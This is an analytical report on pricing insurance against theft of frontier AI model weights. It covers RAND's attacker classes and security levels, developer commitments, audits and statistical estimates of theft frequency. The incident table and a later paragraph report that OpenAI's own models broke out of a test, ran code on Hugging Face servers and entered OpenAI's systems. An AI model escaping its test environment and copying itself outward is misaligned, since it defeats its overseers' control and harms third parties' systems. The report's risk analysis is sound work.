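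Wrong answers make a security measure look less useful than it is. Suppose that companies without a measure are three times as likely to have a breach, but a fifth of those that say they have it don't (both figures are invented). An insurer comparing companies' answers with their insurance claims would find a ratio of about 2.1. A discount based on that ratio would be right on average as long as the share of false answers stayed the same, but the discount gives applicants another reason to say they have the measure.

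Panda and colleagues used game theory to work out when an insurer should check. In their model, some policyholders have invested in security and others haven't, and the insurer can't tell which is which. Anyone can claim the discount. After a breach, the insurer can pay the claim or first audit the policyholder, and it can refuse to pay if the audit shows that the security was missing. Suppose everyone claims the discount. Let φ be the share of policyholders who really made the investment, l the loss and a the cost of an audit. An audit then saves (1 − φ) × l on average, so it is worth its cost if:

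φ ≤ (l − a) ÷ l

Panda and colleagues used a median loss of $170,000 and audit costs of $5,000 to $100,000. When an audit costs $5,000, auditing pays as long as no more than 97% of policyholders are telling the truth. That threshold falls to 41% when an audit costs $100,000. Above the threshold, too few policyholders are lying to justify the expense, so the insurer does best by never auditing, and everyone claims the discount whether they deserve it or not.

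Below the threshold, the insurer should audit at random, just often enough that lying doesn't pay. For a policyholder who cares only about average costs, that means auditing with a probability of:

discount ÷ (yearly probability of a breach × loss)

In the paper's example, the premium is $3,630 and the probability of a breach is 1.5%. A 25% discount is worth about $908, so the insurer should audit about 36% of the claims from policyholders who took it. With a 5% discount, auditing 7% would be enough. The insurer can audit somewhat less when policyholders fear a large loss.

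Panda and colleagues knew of only one case in which an insurer had refused a claim because the policyholder lacked the security it had promised. They concluded that most insurers probably never audit their policyholders' security, though other cases may have been settled privately.

The insurer in the model waits for a claim before auditing because checking every applicant would cost too much. Even the $5,000 audit costs more than the $3,630 premium. A frontier developer would pay $15.4 million a year in the earlier illustration, so an insurer could easily afford to inspect its security before selling the policy. The insurer would also need to inspect it then, because decades might pass before a theft gave it a reason to audit.

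An outside auditor doesn't fully solve the problem if the applicant chooses the auditor. Woods gives the example of Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, which encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator.

### Do insurers improve security?

In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), Talesh, a professor of law and sociology, argues that the security services insurers offer with cyber policies are largely symbolic, reassuring customers and the public but doing little to prevent breaches. He also argues that regulators have deferred to insurers' practices without evidence that those practices work. He based the book on interviews, observation and an analysis of industry documents, with funding mainly from his university and a foundation. These methods can show how insurers behave and what they believe, but they can't measure how many breaches the services prevented.

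The industry's history gives his view some support. For years, cyber insurers concentrated on limiting the damage after an attack, such as by supplying lawyers and restoring systems, and left most security decisions to their customers. An insurer that demanded more could lose business to one that didn't. Trout and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about insurance, also blame competition. They think that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements, they could have spread multifactor login much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware. Insurance can also encourage crime, since criminals may demand more when they expect an insurer to pay the ransom.

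Insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks increased in 2019. Marsh McLennan lists 12 kinds of security measure that became minimum requirements, and companies that lacked any of them risked being unable to buy cover. Multifactor login is now almost universal. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but the attacks also gave companies a strong reason to act.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses reported by the insurer Allianz. Losses rose by about 70% over four years at companies with cyber insurance, compared with 250% across the economy. The difference is large, but companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

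None of this settles whether a discount is justified. An insurer could charge the right prices without improving anyone's security if its assessments identified the safer companies. If it improved every customer's security equally, that would give it no reason to charge some less than others.

### What an assessment needs to earn a discount

To find out whether a security measure reduces losses, an insurer needs many policyholders and frequent claims. Woods calculates that if 0.3% of organisations have an incident each year, a trial of a product that halves the risk would need more than 8,600 organisations to show convincingly that it works. If 5% have an incident, which is roughly the share of companies with a loss in Georgiou and colleagues' data, about 500 would be enough. An insurer observing ten frontier developers would need 50 years to collect 500 annual records and 860 years to collect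 8,600. Even then, the comparison assumes that neither the attacks nor the defences change in the meantime.

A larger sample of companies would help only if the assessment could still distinguish between them. Even with more than 62,000 companies, Gallagher Re could not distinguish those with good security from those with excellent security.

The assessment also works best when attackers look for easy targets. Gallagher Re found that, among Bitsight's security scores, slow patching best predicted ransomware claims. This makes sense if criminals scan the internet for known flaws and attack whoever has them. Woods describes a model in which an attacker exploits any weakness that costs less to exploit than the loot is worth. A company with little to steal can protect itself by closing the cheapest ways in. Frontier model weights are worth enough to justify far more expensive attacks, and a thief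 who wants one particular model won't move on to an easier target.

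## How the security of stored model weights is rated and checked

A defence that stops a lone hacker may be useless against an intelligence agency, so a rating for stored weights has to take the attacker into account. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five classes of attacker and five security levels. Each level is the protection a system needs against the matching class.

### Attackers and their methods

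RAND calls its classes of attacker operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. It also lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could bring a thief closer to the weights. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, breaking into buildings, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Thieves have already used most of them against real organisations.

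For each method and class, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The table counts the methods that score 4 or 5, meaning a chance above 60%, and those that score 1.

| Class | Typical operation | Methods with a chance above 60% | Methods with a chance of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 | 28 |
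| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 | 23 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | 13 | 9 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | 18 | 1 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, help from a state | 29 | 0 |

The biggest qualitative change comes at OC3, where the score for bribery, for example, rises to 4, from 1 for a lone professional. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences differ.

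The scores are based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them the draft scores, and then held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This is a good way to find mistakes, but few experts may have examined the scores that nobody disputed. The final numbers are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, because some experts gave only ranges or comments.

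The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins, suppliers and the abilities of states. An insurer can therefore trust the scores for OC1 to OC3 more than those for OC4 and OC5, which matter most for a frontier developer.

These scores are not probabilities of theft. They assume a target with only the basic defences of an average technology company, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. Each score also covers a single operation, whereas a developer may face many in a year. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, presumably against many different targets.

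RAND's list also includes distillation and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs weights by querying the model. A policy that excluded distillation would need a rating that excluded it too.

### What the security levels require

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives some of the main additions.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
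|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
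| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network, very few trusted suppliers, supervision of everyone with physical access |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND assumes that a state will know of some software flaws that the developer doesn't, so a few layers will probably fail.

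The hardware limit on outgoing data is a good example of how a higher level works. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 10 megabits per second (both figures are invented). Copying the weights would take:

16,000,000 megabits ÷ 10 megabits per second = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days

Even a thief who controlled every computer behind the limit would need more than two weeks to steal the weights, and the developer might notice in that time. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

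RAND first used the scores to assign security measures to levels, then revised the lists with the experts. In the first step, a level had to include defences against any attack method that scored above 1 for the matching class of attacker. A method with a success rate of up to 20% could therefore count as infeasible, though an insurer facing a billion-dollar claim might not want to ignore that risk.

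The levels are worded cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. Both views imply that a developer moving from SL3 to SL5 should get no discount for OC5 risk, because the extra measures would be either unnecessary or ineffective.

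RAND stressed that its lists of recommendations are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It didn't write an examination for SL3, so a developer that claims to be at SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of the recommendations.

A policy that requires a security level also has to specify whether the level is for weights or know-how, because "RAND level 4" alone would be ambiguous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also number their levels for know-how from 1 to 5, and suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

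### Maturity ratings and security levels

Most assessments that cyber insurers use are closer to maturity ratings, which score how complete and well run an organisation's security practices are. One example is the Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. "Zero trust" means checking every request for access, even when it comes from inside the organisation's network. The model has four stages, called Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal.

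RAND uses this model as part of its own scale. SL1 requires at least the Traditional stage, SL2 the Initial stage, SL3 the Advanced stage and SL4 the Optimal stage. The levels have other requirements too, so a company with very mature access controls can still be far from SL4.

A developer might train its staff well, fix software flaws within days, rehearse its response to break-ins and pass an outside audit every year, but let 200 researchers copy the complete weights to other machines for their experiments. If an assessor gave it 5 out of 5 in nine areas and 1 out of 5 for control over the weights, its average would be 4.6. But a thief would need to bribe only one of the 200 researchers, so the developer wouldn't meet SL3, and it might not meet SL2, depending on where the copies end up.

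RAND bases its security levels on the easiest way to steal the weights. It rejects averaging a company's scores, because an average lets strengths make up for a weakness. Excellent defences against hacking do nothing to stop a bribed employee, and one forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine can make the rest of the system irrelevant.

Insurers can compare maturity ratings with claims, which they can't do with RAND's security levels. It is also much easier to check whether a company rehearses for break-ins than whether its system would stop an intelligence agency. Neither kind of rating gives a yearly probability of theft. A maturity rating leaves out who is attacking, and although a security level specifies the attacker, it doesn't cover how often that attacker will try and succeed.

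A rating can also go out of date while the company's defences stay the same, because attackers can improve. RAND scored attackers' abilities as of 2024 and warned that some methods, including attacks on AI software and tricking staff into revealing passwords, could change very quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable. Nevo led the RAND study and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

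There is some evidence that attackers have become more capable. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to Gallagher Re figures in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). If one professional with $10,000 and a good AI model can now do what took a team of ten in 2024, the SL2 measures of 2024 no longer provide the protection that SL2 is meant to provide. An insurer would need to know the date of the assessment and which version of the list of measures the assessor used.

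### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published unusually detailed commitments and has changed them over time. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. It planned to strengthen its security in steps as its models became more capable, and one of the later steps corresponded to SL4.

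In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe how Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to meet such standards while its competitors didn't, less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund think it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't fulfil. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective measures if the cost is comparable.

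Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research.

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An underwriter who mistook ASL-3 for SL3 could give credit for protection that Anthropic doesn't promise.

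Anthropic has also described specific controls. In October 2024 it planned to give staff only temporary access to the weights, and to require a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a physical security device. It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders and to have outside specialists simulate attacks by insiders. The company said many of the controls already existed, but the descriptions were not binding. An underwriter could ask for evidence of each control.

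Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, who worry that some will now weaken their promises without becoming more open about the risks. If they do, the average frontier developer's weights could become easier to steal even though no developer's rating had changed.

Little public information exists about which levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the developers, so the estimate is informed, but it is personal and more than 18 months old.

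Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which is a reason to doubt even the lower end of that estimate. RAND's SL2 requires developers to store weights only on servers, so any company that allowed this had not fully met SL2.

### Turning SL5 into a standard

The task force has begun to write the kind of detailed requirements that RAND left out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents them as changes and additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what else it would have to do. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft.

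The draft puts the most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in even more isolated "weight enclaves", which run only approved and digitally signed code. Each enclave must be in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data should make it impossible to steal the weights even if the other defences fail, and larger transfers must be made on encrypted storage devices. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs.

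These rules are specific enough for an auditor to check. An inspector can find out whether an enclave has an unapproved connection, which is much easier than judging whether a system would "plausibly" stop a powerful state. But version 0.1 of the rules, from March 2026, is preliminary and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The goal is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

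Some problems have no solution yet. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. If the links can't be secured, developers might have to stop training a single model across several distant sites. Current AI chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers generally don't try to defend against physical attacks.

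The draft takes its building requirements from US rules for handling secret intelligence, but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. An insurer would probably want someone independent to approve it. It would also want similar tests for SL3 and SL4, which are closer to the security developers have today.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification, but it does not prescribe a security level. Developers may not make materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, so an insurer can trust these documents somewhat more than ordinary marketing. The law's duty to report safety incidents to the state covers a theft of weights only if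 someone dies or is injured as a result.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to RAND's approach. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt defences to match. They must also report a theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. This requirement makes the code more useful for building a record of thefts, although the reports go to a regulator, not to insurers.

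Both sets of rules also require companies to report on catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's public Risk Reports contain broadly the information regulators expect to receive. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, describing its security measures and discussing how well they work. But the company writes the reports itself and removes sensitive details before publication.

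### Who could check for an insurer

Several outside groups are gaining access to frontier developers, but mostly for purposes other than checking the security of model weights. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

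These four organisations specialise in how models behave and work internally, not in how companies guard their files. An assessor with an employee's access might notice that too many people can copy the weights, but would not have been asked to check. Insurers, like anyone else, can read what the assessors publish, but the exact arrangements for storing weights are likely to be redacted.

The audits that AI companies have promised the White House could be more useful to insurers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. "Model safety" may or may not include theft, so the audits' usefulness depends largely on whether the January standards cover the storage of weights. The agreement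 is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and a promise to the government to hire an auditor doesn't entitle an insurer to see the audit.

Anthropic's own arrangements for outside review have similar gaps. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers see an almost complete text and can publish their criticisms, but not confidential details. Anthropic chooses them for their knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour, so they may not be experts in computer security. Another outside review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures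 worked.

Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, come closest to what an insurer needs. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded elite team that can read the code, try insider attacks and focus on the weights. At SL4, it also recommends manual and automated attempts to extract the weights. A successful attempt reveals a weakness that the developer can fix.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to attackers like the testers. A full rehearsal of an OC4 operation might need 100 people and $10 million, which is about two-thirds of the $15.4 million premium in the earlier illustration. Even then, the testers couldn't lawfully blackmail an employee or tap a phone network. Penetration tests can therefore support a claim to SL2 or SL3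 reasonably well, but a claim to SL4 or SL5 has to rest largely on expert judgement.

An insurer could make access to such tests a condition of cover. The developer would have good reasons to resist, since a detailed report on its weaknesses would be useful to a thief, and RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. Sharing the report with every insurer in a tower of policies would create more places to steal it from. As a compromise, the insurers could jointly choose an auditor to inspect the weight storage on site and tell them only which requirements the developer met or failed.

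Without such an arrangement, insurers would have to charge more to cover their uncertainty. Risk & Insurance reports that Gallagher Re makes this argument about AI models that independent evaluators can't test, saying the result is nearly always "higher premiums, narrower coverage or both". Gallagher Re is concerned with how models behave, but an insurer that can't inspect how weights are stored has the same problem.

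## Estimating how often weights are stolen

An insurer normally estimates frequency by dividing the number of past losses by the number of policyholders and the years it observed them. For weight theft, the unit is the developer-year, meaning one frontier developer observed for one year. Nobody publishes a register of such thefts, so an underwriter would have to compile the count from court cases, news reports and developers' statements.

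### The record up to December 2026

The table lists the best-known leaks, thefts and intrusions at AI developers. The last column shows whether anyone obtained the weights of a frontier model that its developer hadn't released.

| Date | Event | Material involved | Unreleased frontier weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | A Google engineer copies trade secrets | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | No |
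| Early 2023 | A hacker reads an internal OpenAI forum | Staff discussions of AI designs | No |
| March 2023 | Meta's Llama model appears online | The weights | No, Meta had already given them to researchers |
| January 2024 | A Mistral model appears online | The weights of an older model | No, Mistral had already given it to customers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's own models break out of a test | Hundreds of stored secrets at OpenAI | None reported |
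| September 2026 | Someone hides a recorder in an OpenAI conference room | Possibly executives' conversations | No sign of it, according to OpenAI |
| October 2026 | A start-up's AI agents enter Anthropic's business systems | Meeting notes, pay details, Slack messages | No, according to Anthropic |
| 2026 | An anonymous user posts what is supposedly part of an Anthropic model | One file of 772 | Claimed but unverified |

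RAND counted two leaks, Llama and the Mistral model. Meta had sent Llama to approved researchers, and a copy was online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had handed out copies, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well they guarded their own storage. The leaks would matter more to an insurer whose policy also covered copies held by partners.

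The Google engineer, Linwei Ding, uploaded the documents to his personal cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the jury found he had stolen, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. It doesn't mention weights. In August 2026 the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld seven for trade secret theft (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

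The New York Times reported the OpenAI forum breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The hacker read discussions of AI designs but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public.

In a more recent case, OpenAI's surveillance specialists found a recorder on 30 September 2026 in the back of a television, in a room where executives often discussed confidential research (Forlini (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing it. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (ABC News (2026), *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*).

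In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems but said nobody had reached source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).

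The July incident was an automated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI revealed that its own models, not a human thief, had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems. An insurance policy would have to specify whether a model copying its own weights to an outside computer counts as theft.

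The anonymous upload is the hardest to classify. In *numbat*, burner22 claims to have a copy of an Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters, taken partway through training. The description lists 772 files of weights totalling about 7.7 terabytes, but the upload includes only the first, roughly 0.1% of the total. That file could be a thief's proof or the only one a hoaxer has. Anthropic could compare it with its own files, but an insurer would have to rely on Anthropic for the result.

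Without that upload, the number of known thefts of unreleased frontier weights is zero.

### What reporting rules would reveal

The two AI-specific rules described earlier would add little to the public record, since California's covers only thefts that lead to death or injury and reports under the European code go to a regulator. Disclosures required by American securities law could add more. A listed company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to their decisions. This rule already applies to Google and Meta, and would apply to Anthropic once it is listed. The theft of a flagship model would almost certainly be material, but a break-in that didn't reach the weights might not be.

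Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe ones, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The database could collect near misses that no company would otherwise publish. However, anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots, because readers could often guess which of ten frontier developers had filed a report.

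No rule can make a developer report a theft that it hasn't noticed.

### What zero thefts can support

Suppose an insurer has observed ten developers for four years each, or 40 developer-years, without a theft. (This is an illustration, since there is no agreed list of frontier developers.) Dividing zero by 40 gives a frequency of zero, which would make the insurance almost free. The insurer can instead work out how high the true rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If thefts happen independently at a constant rate λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is:

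P(no thefts) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% a year

That is a pessimistic figure, and a premium should reflect the average. To get an average, a statistician starts with a prior, a spread of plausible rates chosen before looking at the data, and updates it. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for someone who doesn't want to assume much, has the effect of adding half a theft to the count:

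mean rate = (thefts + 0.5) ÷ n = 0.5 ÷ 40 = 1.25% a year

Another common prior treats every rate as equally likely. It adds one whole theft to the count, which gives an estimated rate of 2.5%. With a theft costing $1 billion and a 35% loading, as in the earlier illustration, the premium would be $19 million under the first prior, $38 million under the second, and $115 million if the insurer charged for the upper bound.

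A single theft would change these estimates considerably.

| Thefts in 40 developer-years | Mean rate (Jeffreys prior) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 3.75% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 15.7% |

If Anthropic confirmed that the anonymous upload was genuine, or if the insurer decided to count Llama, the mean would triple.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stayed the same for four years. If it instead doubled every year, because models became more valuable and attacks cheaper, the absence of known thefts in the early years would be weak evidence about the current rate. The 40 developer-years would count as only 18.75 at the current rate (10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25), and the upper bound would be 16%. The upper bound for next year's policy, after another doubling, would be 32%.

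### Thefts that nobody notices

A developer may never find out that its model weights were stolen, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. The owner of a stolen lorry, by contrast, knows that it is gone. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026), a report on the theft of AI hardware, describes one such theft in 2026.

If p is the probability that a theft becomes known, the upper bound becomes:

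upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × p)

If half of thefts go unnoticed, the bound doubles from 7.5% to 15%. If developers notice half and the public hears about half of those, then p, the share of thefts that become public, is 0.25 and the bound is 30%. If p is 0.1, the bound is 75%. The clean record can't show which value of p is right, because it would look the same to an insurer whether there had been no thefts or several undiscovered ones.

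Espionage cases suggest that p could be low, at least for the first few years after a theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, passed designs to the Soviet Union and confessed only in 1950. Ding started copying documents in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024. The judge described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a more careful thief might never appear in the record.

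Delays in discovering thefts also reduce the evidence. If discovery typically takes two years, the most recent 20 of the 40 developer-years provide almost no information, and the upper bound is again about 15%.

The chance that a theft is discovered probably depends on the thief. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the developer, and someone who posts weights online reveals the theft publicly. An intelligence agency would rather use its copy in secret. Known thefts would therefore overstate the share committed by criminals and leakers, and an insurer that relied on them would reward the wrong defences.

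Some undiscovered thefts cost the insurer nothing, because a developer can't claim the cost of investigating a theft it doesn't know about. The frequency of *discovered* thefts is therefore the right one for pricing cover for investigation costs, and correcting it for hidden thefts would overcharge the developer. Liability cover is different, because a stolen copy might harm someone years later and so reveal the theft.

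Better detection can also make a careful developer look worse. OpenAI found the recorder because it has a team that searches rooms for them. A developer without such a team might have had the same device in its conference room and still have a clean record. An insurer that raised premiums after every reported incident would discourage developers from looking.

### How much one theft should change the price

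Actuaries use credibility to decide how far to trust a short record. Credibility, written Z, is the weight from 0 to 1 that goes to observed losses, and the rest goes to a prior estimate:

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

The classical standard for frequency gives full weight to the record only if there are enough claims for the count to have a 90% chance of being within 5% of its expected value. When claims are independent, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the number expected, and 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations. So the insurer needs n claims, where:

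1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

If ten frontier developers each had a 1% yearly chance of theft, there would be one theft every ten years on average. At that rate, it would take more than 10,000 years for the number of thefts to reach roughly the number of claims that American cyber insurers together received each week in 2025.

With fewer claims, the classical method gives the record partial weight:

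Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082)

After one claim, the observed theft rate gets a weight of about 3% in the new estimate. Suppose the prior estimate is 1% and the insurer sees one theft in 40 developer-years, an observed rate of 2.5%. The new estimate is 0.03 × 2.5% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.05%. The first confirmed theft of a frontier model would therefore raise the premium by less than 5%, which underwriters would not accept. With no claims the weight is zero, so a clean record could not lower the premium, however long it lasted.

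The classical method works badly here because it asks only whether the record is precise, and ignores how good the alternative is. An imprecise record may still deserve weight if the prior estimate is largely a guess. Bühlmann credibility, named after the Swiss actuary who developed it, takes this into account:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of developer-years observed, and k is how many developer-years of evidence the prior estimate is worth. If thefts are independent, k equals the prior estimate divided by its variance. An underwriter who thinks the rate is 1%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, should use a k of 0.01 ÷ 0.01², or 100. The table shows how this underwriter, and two others who also start at 1%, would respond to 40 developer-years of evidence.

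| Value of the prior, in developer-years | Weight on the record | Estimate after no thefts | Estimate after one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 0.33% | 2.00% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.71% | 1.43% |
| 500 | 7% | 0.93% | 1.11% |

The least certain underwriter would charge six times as much after one theft as after none, while the most certain would charge only 20% more. But all three need a prior estimate based on something other than past thefts of weights.

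### Asking experts

RAND's study shows one way to collect expert opinion, but its experts judged how likely a single operation was to succeed, whereas an insurer needs to know how many thefts to expect in a year. RAND also published rounded averages, but an insurer would want the individual answers, because how it combines them can affect the estimate more than any one expert's opinion.

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of theft at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% (invented figures). The median is 1%, which gives a premium of $15.4 million in the earlier illustration. The mean is 5.3%, which gives about $82 million. If the insurer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because expected loss is proportional to frequency. The 20% estimate then accounts for three-quarters of the premium.

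Testing the experts first can reduce this problem. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also give ranges for quantities that the organiser already knows or soon will, and the estimates of those whose ranges prove accurate and narrow count for more. For example, an insurer could ask how many ransomware claims there will be next quarter. But someone who forecasts ransomware well may know little about foreign intelligence agencies.

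The best-informed people have reasons not to share all they know. Many of RAND's experts worked for frontier AI companies, which would be buying the insurance. Government specialists may know of thefts that they can't discuss, though some might be able to give an estimate without explaining it.

Experts can account for changes that haven't yet affected the record, such as cheaper attacks or a new security system, which is useful when attackers are adapting quickly. But their judgments are hard to check, and experts who read the same alarming news may all raise their estimates together.

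### Near misses

Incidents that stop short of theft are more common than thefts, so they seem to offer more data. An insurer could multiply the yearly rate of intrusions by the chance that an intrusion reaches the weights. Five incidents in the table involved a developer's own offices or systems: the Google documents, the OpenAI forum, the models inside OpenAI's systems, the recorder and the Anthropic intrusion. Over the illustrative 40 developer-years, that is a rate of 12.5% a year per developer.

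None of the five is known to have reached the weights. Applying the Jeffreys prior to that second step gives a chance of 0.5 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 8%, and multiplying the figures for the two steps gives a theft rate of about 1%. This is almost the same as the 1.25% from the direct count because both rest on the same absence of thefts. Near misses improve the estimate only if the insurer can learn from some other source how often an intruder gets from the first break-in to the weights.

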